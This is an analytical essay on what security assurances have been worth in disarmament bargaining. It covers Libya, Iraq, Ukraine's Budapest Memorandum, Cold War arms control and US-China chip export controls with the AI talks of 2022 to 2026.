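Other governments asked what a promise of safety was worth before Iran did. American officials told Libya that they wanted it to change its policies, not its government. They told Iraq that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power. Russia, the neighbour Ukraine feared most, signed a promise to respect Ukraine's borders. All three countries gave up their weapons or weapons programmes, but in very different ways.

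### Libya from Lockerbie to the secret talks

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. The two governments demanded that Libya hand over the men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, point out that Qaddafi could meet all five demands and stay in power. The Reagan administration had wanted him gone, and its 1986 bombing of Libya had not changed Libyan policies.

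The UN sanctions of 1992 banned flights to and from Libya and sales of arms and aircraft parts. In 1993 the Security Council added a freeze on Libyan funds abroad and a ban on some oil equipment. Libya's economy shrank by 30 percent that year, though low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement caused part of the decline. He also faced a coup attempt and then an Islamist revolt.

Gaddafi had no one in Washington to bargain with. In early 1992 he had made approaches through two former American officials, but neither drew much interest. The families of the Lockerbie victims opposed any compromise until Libya had settled the bombing case.

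By 1997 African and Arab governments were pressing to end the sanctions. In August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, and the Security Council promised to suspend its sanctions when the suspects arrived. Qaddafi suspected that the trial would be used to remove him from power. In February 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, assured him by letter that it would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived on 5 April, and the UN suspended the sanctions.

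American, British and Libyan officials began meeting secretly the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans said they would keep their own sanctions until they had a weapons agreement. But they wanted to finish the Lockerbie case first, and their intelligence showed no imminent threat. They suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

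Libya used the delay to expand its nuclear weapons program. In September 2000 it received two advanced centrifuges, with 10,000 more on order, and by early 2002 it had a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It therefore had a larger program to trade away if the talks resumed, or to keep if they didn't.

The Bush administration restarted the talks in October 2001. A year later Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi that a weapons deal would bring normal relations. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion. In October the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. There was then little point in denying the programme, and Libya soon let American and British experts inspect its sites. The episode fits well with Pauly's advice to show a target how much the sender already knows.

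Qaddafi still wanted an assurance that Washington would stop seeking regime change if he disarmed, and British officials brokered it. They had also persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton, then an under secretary of state who favoured regime change, off the negotiating team. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

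Libya then moved first, but relief soon followed. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted wider nuclear inspections in early 2004. The United States lifted its travel ban in February, began easing its trade sanctions in April and lifted most of the rest in September. The United States kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, so it still had some relief to withhold.

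### Did the invasion of Iraq frighten Qaddafi?

Libya's announcement came six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Vice President Cheney treated the timing as proof that the war had worked. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said the capture "didn't have anything to do" with the announcement.

Jentleson and Whytock side mostly with Armitage. Libya had made its first offer almost four years before the invasion, and British officials thought it was ready to deal by March 2003. It also had a strong economic motive. American companies had built much of its oil industry, and after years of sanctions Libyan engineers were searching junkyards for parts. Jentleson and Whytock doubt that force mattered most, but they accept that it played some part, and one American official told them that Iraq had a "demonstration effect".

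The 1999 offer shows that Qaddafi was interested in a deal before the invasion of Iraq, but he might not have gone through with one. He ordered the centrifuges after the offer, and he admitted inspectors only after the invasion and the seizure of the ship. Fear may explain why he acted in 2003 better than it explains why he wanted an agreement. The witnesses are not much help, because nearly all of them had something to defend. Cheney was defending the war, Indyk was defending his own talks, and Qaddafi's son was unlikely to say that his father had been scared.

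Comparing Qaddafi's conduct before and after he received assurances is a more useful test of their effect. He made no concessions to a government that wanted to overthrow him, but made large ones after hearing repeatedly that it did not. UN sanctions, an economic slump and an Islamist revolt also came between the two periods, so the change cannot be attributed to the assurances alone.

### Libya in 2011 and the lesson others drew

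In February 2011 Libyans rebelled, and by mid-March Qaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians. A coalition led by the United States began bombing two days later. Its members went on to help the rebels and press Qaddafi to step down, and rebels killed him in October.

It is arguable whether the 2011 intervention broke the promise of 2003. Western governments left Qaddafi in power for more than seven years after he agreed to disarm, and turned against him over his treatment of a rebellion, so they had not used disarmament as a trick to remove him. Nobody had promised to protect him from his own people. But this would not comfort another dictator much, because once he has disarmed, any later quarrel can end the same way.

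Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt Qaddafi's fate had vindicated its decision to build a bomb, and that Iranian hard-liners were citing Libya as a reason to concede nothing at talks that week in Kazakhstan. Neither example shows that the events in Libya in 2011 changed what a government did. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the bombing of Libya began. Iran signed its interim deal less than eight months after the Kazakhstan talks, so the hard-liners had not prevailed by then.

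It is unclear whether Qaddafi's weapons programme would have saved him. In 2003, Western intelligence agencies thought Libya might be able to build a warhead by 2007, but analysts later decided they had overestimated its abilities. Even so, knowing that Qaddafi accepted an American assurance and that American aircraft later helped to overthrow him is enough to make a leader more cautious.

### Iraq's written exit

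Iraq's written terms looked better than Libya's. After a coalition drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, give up any work on nuclear weapons, and declare what it possessed within 15 days. The IAEA would inspect the nuclear sites, and a new commission, UNSCOM, would handle the rest.

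Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. The ban on selling goods to Iraq had a vaguer test: the Council would review it every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". The arms embargo would stay until the Council decided otherwise.

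The weak point in paragraph 22 was that relief required the Council's agreement, which the United States or Britain could veto. MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991), published less than seven weeks after the resolution, reported that both governments had again said they would keep the sanctions until Saddam lost power.

American policy may have been less fixed than that. *Hope Not a Policy*, a study of the 1991 crisis, calls regime change "a vague hope" and says the actual plan was to contain Iraq until Saddam or a successor gave in to the UN's demands. In a statement quoted by The Washington Institute, the Clinton administration said that Saddam's fall would not be enough, because any successor would have to comply too. But the same statement ruled out reconciliation with Saddam, and Iraqi officials could judge American policy only by its public statements.

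The clearest of these came on 26 March 1997. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, her first on the subject as secretary of state, Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every resolution, but added that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful", in effect announcing that Iraq could not meet the condition.

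Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, protested the next day. His *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* quoted paragraph 22 against her. Much of the letter is propaganda, but on this point his reading was better than hers. The resolution applied Albright's wider test of Iraq's general behaviour only to what Iraq could buy, not to what it could sell, which was mostly oil.

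In February 1998 Annan negotiated a new inspection agreement in Baghdad. The Clinton administration made clear that it would oppose easing the sanctions even if Iraq complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

### Disarming without cooperating

By then Iraq had lost most of its prohibited weapons. Albright herself said in her speech that inspectors had dismantled its chemical and biological production plants, destroyed most of its missiles and removed its nuclear material. She also accused Iraq of blocking inspectors, hiding documents and falsifying evidence. Iraq made major disclosures about its biological weapons only in 1995, after the official who had run much of the deception defected.

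Cortright and Lopez report that after the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended in the 1990s. The group also concluded that Iraq had destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock in 1991 without telling the inspectors. Iraq therefore had few weapons left but no good way to prove this.

Saddam had little reason to cooperate fully if he doubted that doing so would bring sanctions relief. Cortright and Lopez cite estimates that sanctions cost Iraq up to $250 billion in oil revenue. If he thought full disclosure had a 2 percent chance of bringing relief, it was worth about $5 billion to him, and harsher sanctions would have added very little to that.

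Saddam Hussein also had to weigh the risks of openness. Destroying his weapons already ensured that nobody could catch him with them, and proving their destruction mostly helped his enemies. Each admission gave Washington fresh proof that he had lied. The inspectors saw much of his security apparatus, which was dangerous because he knew that Washington wanted to remove him. Uncertainty about his weapons might also keep Iran at a distance.

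Saddam Hussein had some reason to cooperate a little. Other members of the Security Council wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, and the more reasonable Iraq seemed, the harder it was for Washington to keep their support for sanctions. This gave him an incentive to appear cooperative to France and Russia, but not to tell inspectors everything.

The lack of a believable offer to end sanctions doesn't fully explain Iraq's behaviour. Iraq lied from its first declarations, in April 1991, which left out its biological weapons programme. President Bush had already urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam that February, so the order of events can't establish whether Saddam was reacting to American hostility or would have lied anyway. He may also have hoped to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended, in which case a believable offer might have brought better cooperation for a few years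 and a new programme later. It is safer to say that American policy removed a good reason to cooperate than that Iraq would otherwise have cooperated.

On 31 October 1998 President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it official American policy to support removing Saddam's government. Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM the same day. It backed down two weeks later, under threat of air strikes, and the inspectors returned. UNSCOM withdrew them in mid-December, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of invasion, and the United States invaded four months later. The threat of force got the inspectors into the country, but it could not make Saddam believe that their findings would protect him, and the findings did not prevent the invasion.

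### What Ukraine controlled and what it was paid

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,800 Soviet nuclear warheads that it could not launch because Moscow held the codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might eventually have found a way around the codes, but they would have had to do so while the economy was collapsing. When Ukraine gave up the warheads, it lost the chance to build a working deterrent, along with a large amount of valuable uranium and most of its bargaining power.

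The Clinton administration at first kept up its predecessor's hard line, pressing Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. Euromaidan Press (2014) describes a policy review in the spring of 1993 that led the administration to offer partnership and release aid more flexibly. It also offered to help Ukraine and Russia reach a settlement. Later that year, members of the Ukrainian parliament argued for keeping the weapons, and Washington increased its offers.

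According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of scrapping the missiles, and security assurances. Ukraine, Russia and the United States dealt with the first two in the Trilateral Statement of January 1994. Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia, which would dilute the uranium and return it as fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would pay for dismantling and give economic aid.

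Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel and warheads in stages. In the first ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium while Ukraine handed over at least 200 warheads. Either side could stop if the other did. This part of the bargain worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994 and signed the security assurances that day in Budapest with the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States. The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994) has six short points.

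| Subject | What the three powers promised | What they did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Any penalty for a power that violates them |
| Force | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | To defend Ukraine if someone else does |
| Economic pressure | Not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their own interests | A way to decide what counts as coercion |
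| Help | To seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression with nuclear weapons | Help against an attack with ordinary weapons |
| Nuclear attack | Not to use nuclear weapons on Ukraine unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear power | Any way to enforce the pledge |
| Consultation | To consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments | To act on the result |

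In the first five points of the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States "reaffirm" commitments they had already made elsewhere, mainly in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Only the sixth, which calls for consultations, added a new procedure. The fourth relies on the Security Council, where Russia could veto any action, including action against itself.

The English text uses "assurances" for these promises, but the Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use the ordinary word for "guarantees". The Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* quotes a Hungarian newspaper that missed the difference at the time and reported "security guarantees". American diplomats preferred "assurances" because "guarantee" suggested a duty like the one NATO members have to each other. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine had asked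 for guarantees and did not get them.

Whether the Budapest Memorandum's title says "assurances" or "guarantees" matters less than what the signatories agreed to do. Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to attack Ukraine (a negative guarantee), but none of them promised to defend it (a positive guarantee). If Russia broke its promise, the United States and Britain had to consult with Ukraine.

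### What 2014 and 2022 did to the promise

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, breaking its promises in the memorandum about force and borders. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent aid to Ukraine, which was more than the memorandum required. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014, but registration gave it no new way to enforce Russia's promises.

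In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again. He warned that if they failed, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994.

Washington and London kept the letter of their promises, and Ukraine was still invaded. That is worse for future agreements than bad faith would be, because a target state cannot protect itself by choosing more honest partners. It has to ask what its partners will do if another signatory cheats. The problem is harder for Iran and North Korea, because the promise they want would come from the country they fear.

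The guarantees under discussion for Ukraine in 2025 and early 2026 were attempts to fix these faults. In September 2025, 26 governments said they would contribute to a force to support Ukraine after a ceasefire. In January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to station troops there. Zelensky also wanted the US Congress to approve any American guarantee, to make it harder for a later president to drop. A guarantee backed by troops in Ukraine is harder to abandon than a written promise, since an attack would probably hit those troops too. But the troops were to arrive after a ceasefire, which gave Russia a reason to refuse one.

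### What three selected cases can show

Iraq disarmed without a credible assurance, so assurances are not strictly necessary for disarmament, but it withheld proof that it had disarmed. Libya opened its sites and Ukraine shipped its warheads on a schedule that both sides could check, and each had some reason to think that openness would benefit it. This may be the most useful difference between the three cases for a sender that wants to verify an agreement.

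Libya, Iraq and Ukraine were in very different situations. Ukraine was friendly to the West and could not fire its nuclear weapons, Libya was years from having any, and Iraq had just lost a war. The three cases are also famous because they ended badly, which makes security assurances look more fragile than they may be. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads, and each received a nearly identical memorandum in Budapest on the same day as Ukraine. Russia has not invaded either country. Belarus stayed a close ally of Moscow and Kazakhstan kept on good terms with it, which probably protected them more than the memorandums did.

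Qaddafi and the Ukrainian government both accepted promises that turned out to be weak, partly because they were also getting money, trade or fuel. Governments bargaining today know what happened to them and are likely to ask for more than a signed promise.

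## Superpower cases from 1963 and from 1979 to 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained as rough equals, since each could destroy the other, whereas North Korea, Iran, Libya, Iraq and Ukraine all bargained with much stronger states. In 1963 President Kennedy opened with a conciliatory step, and a treaty followed within two months. In 1979 NATO opened with a threat and an offer of talks, and a treaty came eight years later.

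### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In his speech *American University Commencement* on 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, so it gave up little at first by stopping, and it could resume testing at any time.

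Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between Moscow and Washington for emergencies. In July American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to write the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which their governments signed on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground.

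The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these events in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a test of whether unilateral first steps can reduce tension, the idea behind Osgood's GRIT. He thought the steps had reduced tension, and that Washington rather than Moscow then slowed the process. It did so because public hopes for further agreements were higher than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, thinks the exchange went further than Etzioni realised. Bunn also counts matching cuts in defence budgets, bomb-material production and troops in Central Europe, and says Etzioni missed the steps that continued under President Johnson.

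Much of this might have happened without the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war the previous October, and American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech* places the speech in the cooling-off that followed. The Nation's *JFK’s Presidential Courage* argues that the crisis led Kennedy to look for ways to avoid another one, and Khrushchev had the same reason to do so. The test-ban talks that Kennedy announced in the speech had also been agreed beforehand by him, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, according to the JFK Library's *American University Commencement Address*.

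The objection applies to some of the steps more than others. The Soviet Union had accepted the hotline proposal in April, so the hotline is no evidence for Etzioni's reading. The test ban is mixed evidence. Khrushchev had rejected a ban that exempted underground tests when the West proposed one in August 1962, and he accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, three weeks after the speech. But by then he was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the ban, and had less reason to accommodate it. The bomber order fits Etzioni's reading best because it needed no negotiation, though Soviet planners already preferred missiles and nobody could inspect the factories. The speech probably helped two governments that already wanted a deal to reach one faster, but it is hard to conclude more from a single summer.

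The treaty did not ban underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The negotiators therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### NATO's threat and offer

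In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. The United States had no comparable missile in Europe. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that the Soviet advantage was growing.

On 12 December 1979 NATO (1979) announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. It also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles on both sides. The limits would have to be equal and verifiable. The United States would also withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe whatever the Soviet Union did.

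Stationing missiles is a military measure, but NATO combined it with an offer, much as a sender combines sanctions with an offer of relief. The missiles would not be ready until late 1983, so the Soviet Union had almost four years to make a deal and avoid them. That gave NATO the kind of deadline Schelling thought compellence needs.

NATO's threat was clearer than its offer. It said it needed a commitment to deployment for its own defence, and because it wanted the missiles anyway, the threat was easy to believe. But it promised only to examine its missile requirements "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". A Soviet official could not have worked out from the announcement how many SS-20s his country would have to give up to stop the whole deployment, or whether any number would be enough.

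Moscow at first refused to negotiate. "We are not prepared to hold talks on such a basis," the Soviet spokesman Leonid Zamyatin said, according to *Soviets reaffirm stand* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. The National Security Archive adds that some people in Moscow saw NATO's decision as the "last drop" that left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union did that month. Even if that was partly an excuse, the threat had soured relations before it brought any benefit. The two sides did hold preliminary discussions in 1980.

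### From the zero option to the walkout

In November 1981 President Reagan made the offer specific by proposing to cancel all 572 American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20 and all its older missiles of the same class. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by former American officials, reports that some supporters of this "zero option" seem to have liked it because they expected the Soviets to refuse. It looked like a poor trade to Moscow, since the Soviet Union would scrap missiles it had already paid for while NATO would cancel missiles it had only planned to deploy.

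The table follows the main positions of the two sides over the next six years.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1982 | No missiles of this class on either side, anywhere | 300 missiles and aircraft for each side in Europe by 1990, with British and French weapons counted as American |
| Autumn 1983 | Up to 420 warheads each, worldwide | A Soviet cut of 572 warheads if NATO deploys nothing |
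| Autumn 1985 | Zero, or equal limits as low as possible | 243 SS-20s in Europe, with British and French weapons no longer counted |
| October 1986 to March 1987 | Zero, or 100 warheads each outside Europe | None in Europe, and 100 for each side elsewhere |
| July 1987 | Zero worldwide, including shorter-range missiles | The same |

In mid-1982, the chief negotiators tried a compromise of their own, later known as the "walk in the woods". Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe. The Americans would have had 300 warheads to the Soviets' 225, but only on slow cruise missiles, and they would have given up the Pershing II. Neither government supported the compromise.

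Bohlen and colleagues think that the Soviet government had little interest in a compromise at this stage because it expected protesters in Western Europe to stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. Enormous crowds were demonstrating against the missiles, and the governments that had agreed to host them faced elections, but those governments went ahead with the deployment. When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks and also broke off the separate talks on long-range strategic weapons.

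### The return to talks and the 1987 treaty

By the end of 1984 Moscow was signalling that it wanted to resume talks. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to do so, and talks began again in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The historian Stephan Kieninger credits the American secretary of state, George Shultz, with a step-by-step approach in which solving small problems would make the large ones easier. Shultz also refused to let the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan block a missile treaty.

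The Soviets had their own condition, that any deal on these missiles wait for agreements on strategic weapons and on Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev wavered on this before dropping it in February 1987. In April he agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile whose range the Soviets put at 400 kilometres, below the 500-kilometre threshold for the treaty's ban. In August West Germany promised to scrap its own shorter-range Pershings once the superpowers had eliminated theirs.

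Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), and the United States destroyed 846 (677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range).

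The INF Treaty was also the first to put American and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). They checked declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could visit sites at short notice for ten years afterwards. Some were posted permanently outside a missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The post at Votkinsk was needed because workers there also built a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was practically identical to that of the banned SS-20. The Soviets disclosed this only in the last weeks of negotiation, and the treaty would have failed without a way to tell the two missiles apart.

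### Why the Soviet Union accepted zero

Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have ended as they did without the American missiles. As former American officials, they might be expected to think so, but there is also Soviet evidence for their view. The National Security Archive says that the Soviet military leadership supported the treaty because the American missiles could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The timing also fits, since Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power. But the deployment explains the Soviet return better than it explains the treaty's terms, because missiles were arriving throughout 1984 and the Soviet position barely moved until Gorbachev changed it.

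Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West so he could spend less on the military and reform the economy. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, place the treaty in the context of his much larger plan to abolish nuclear weapons. The best single document is a memorandum of 25 February 1987 in which his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the missile treaty from the other talks. Yakovlev based his case mainly on American politics rather than Soviet security. He argued that a scandal had weakened Reagan, that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office, and that the initiative would distract Europeans from the Soviet nuclear test due the next day. The Politburo agreed within a day. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, Gorbachev began cutting Soviet forces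 in 1988 without asking for American cuts in return. NATO's leverage does not easily explain those cuts.

Protests in Europe made the zero option attractive to NATO governments but also gave the Soviets a reason to wait until 1983. In 1987, the same governments accepted the elimination of shorter-range missiles partly because they dreaded another fight over deployment. Yakovlev's memorandum shows that Gorbachev's circle was also watching European opinion.

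The American deployment and the new Soviet leader probably both mattered. Gorbachev would have had nothing to show his generals in return for giving up the SS-20s if there had been no American missiles to remove. Under an older leader, the missiles might have stayed on both sides for years. Three Soviet leaders had refused the zero option before Gorbachev accepted most of it, so the offer was useful mainly because it was still open when the Soviet government changed its mind.

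### What differs between equals

A government that threatens a rival of similar strength has to allow for retaliation in kind. After the deployment began, the Soviet Union placed more nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so for a time NATO's threat left both sides worse off. Iran, by contrast, can disrupt shipping but cannot cut the United States off from the world's banks.

A state negotiating with an equal also has to accept limits on itself. The INF Treaty sent Soviet inspectors to Utah, which made some officials in Washington uneasy, whereas the United States opened none of its own sites in return for inspections in Iraq or North Korea. A leader can give way more easily when both sides accept the same rules, because he can present the result as a mutual concession. The State Department's *Milestones* history describes an earlier exchange of this kind, in which the Soviet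 Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States removed its own from Turkey to settle the Cuban crisis.

In such a trade, each side's reward for complying is the other's restraint. That removes several problems that ruined the deals with North Korea, since nobody has to raise money for fuel oil or finish a reactor on time. The benefit also continues after the last missile is gone, and either side can end it by building again. The last step of a staged agreement needs both features. Agreeing on what counts as equal is harder. The two sides argued for years about British and French weapons, about aircraft, and about missiles in Asia, and the Soviet Union still had to destroy more than twice as many missiles for both sides to reach zero.

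The Soviet Union also risked much less than Libya or Ukraine. Both superpowers kept thousands of long-range warheads, which Bohlen and colleagues call "strategic insurance". If the United States had broken its word, the Soviet Union would have lost a class of missiles but kept its ability to deter an attack. The assurance dilemma hardly arises for a state in that position. For the same reason, the treaty is weak evidence of whether a state would trade away the one weapon it relies on to survive.

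The Soviet Union was not rewarded for building the SS-20. It paid for the missiles, provoked a deployment against itself, and in the end neither side had any. An equal restriction therefore gives other states little reason to copy the offender, but it may give them a reason to build something to trade. NATO obtained the Soviet cuts partly by building missiles that it later destroyed. Bohlen and colleagues point out that in 2012 NATO had no comparable bargaining chip to persuade Russia to cut its short-range nuclear weapons.

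Enforcement in kind also has a weakness, because it works only if each side can see what the other is doing. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. Russia denied it, and after years of argument the United States withdrew. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, leaving both countries free to build the missiles again.

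## Chip restrictions and AI talks between the United States and China

China, like the Soviet Union in the 1980s, can respond to American pressure with similar pressure of its own. American companies design the best AI chips, while China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. Since 2022 each government has cut off some of the other's supplies and later eased some of its restrictions. The two governments have also held occasional talks about the dangers of AI.

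### Chip controls and the first AI talks, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed products that fell just below the performance limits, and a year later the US government tightened the rules to cover them. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls this approach "freeze-in-place". The chips China can buy stay at a fixed level of performance while American chips improve, so the gap widens.

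In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks devoted to AI. American officials said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, and the Chinese delegation objected to the restrictions at the meeting. The talks produced no joint statement.

When Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts. Sixteen days later the United States restricted exports of more chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals with military and electronic uses, to the United States.

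In its last weeks the Biden administration also published a rule requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally replace it for another 18 months. Meanwhile, as Reuters explains, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent out the computing power to Chinese companies.

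### The H20 and the trade truce of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under the 2023 limits. The chip is too slow to train large models well, but its memory suits inference, which means running a trained model. In April 2025, shortly after China put seven rare earths under export control, Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July Nvidia said the White House had assured the company that it would get the licences.

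American officials gave conflicting explanations for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested it was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate in June that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". According to Rhodium Group, officials first described the April ban as a bargaining chip in July. Even if they had planned to use it that way from the start, they did not tell China in April what it had to do to get the ban lifted.

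The decision also met opposition in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. He wanted a performance limit on exported chips that would stay just above what China could make at the time.

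On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in South Korea. China suspended the broad rare-earth controls it had announced that month and, soon afterwards, its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States lowered some tariffs and openly traded away an export control by suspending a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one.

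### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The main chip was Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's best products. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief by FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the decision, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20.

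Trump gave a commercial reason for the sales, saying they would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). FDD reports that he also claimed to have discussed the arrangement with Xi. Two Democratic lawmakers asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement between the governments. Trump had not announced any condition on how China develops or uses AI.

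In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences and began reviewing applications case by case. The new rule added security requirements for individual sales, but it did not require the Chinese government to change any policy.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* says that Trump avoided confronting Xi over AI competition both in Beijing and at their September meeting in Washington.

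The September meeting produced an agreement on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

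The United States also set limits on the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as warning that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 16 November, hours before Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent had pushed for such action for months, but that advisers who wanted looser controls and Trump's efforts to court Xi had delayed it. An espionage scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just drawn Trump's attention to chip smuggling.

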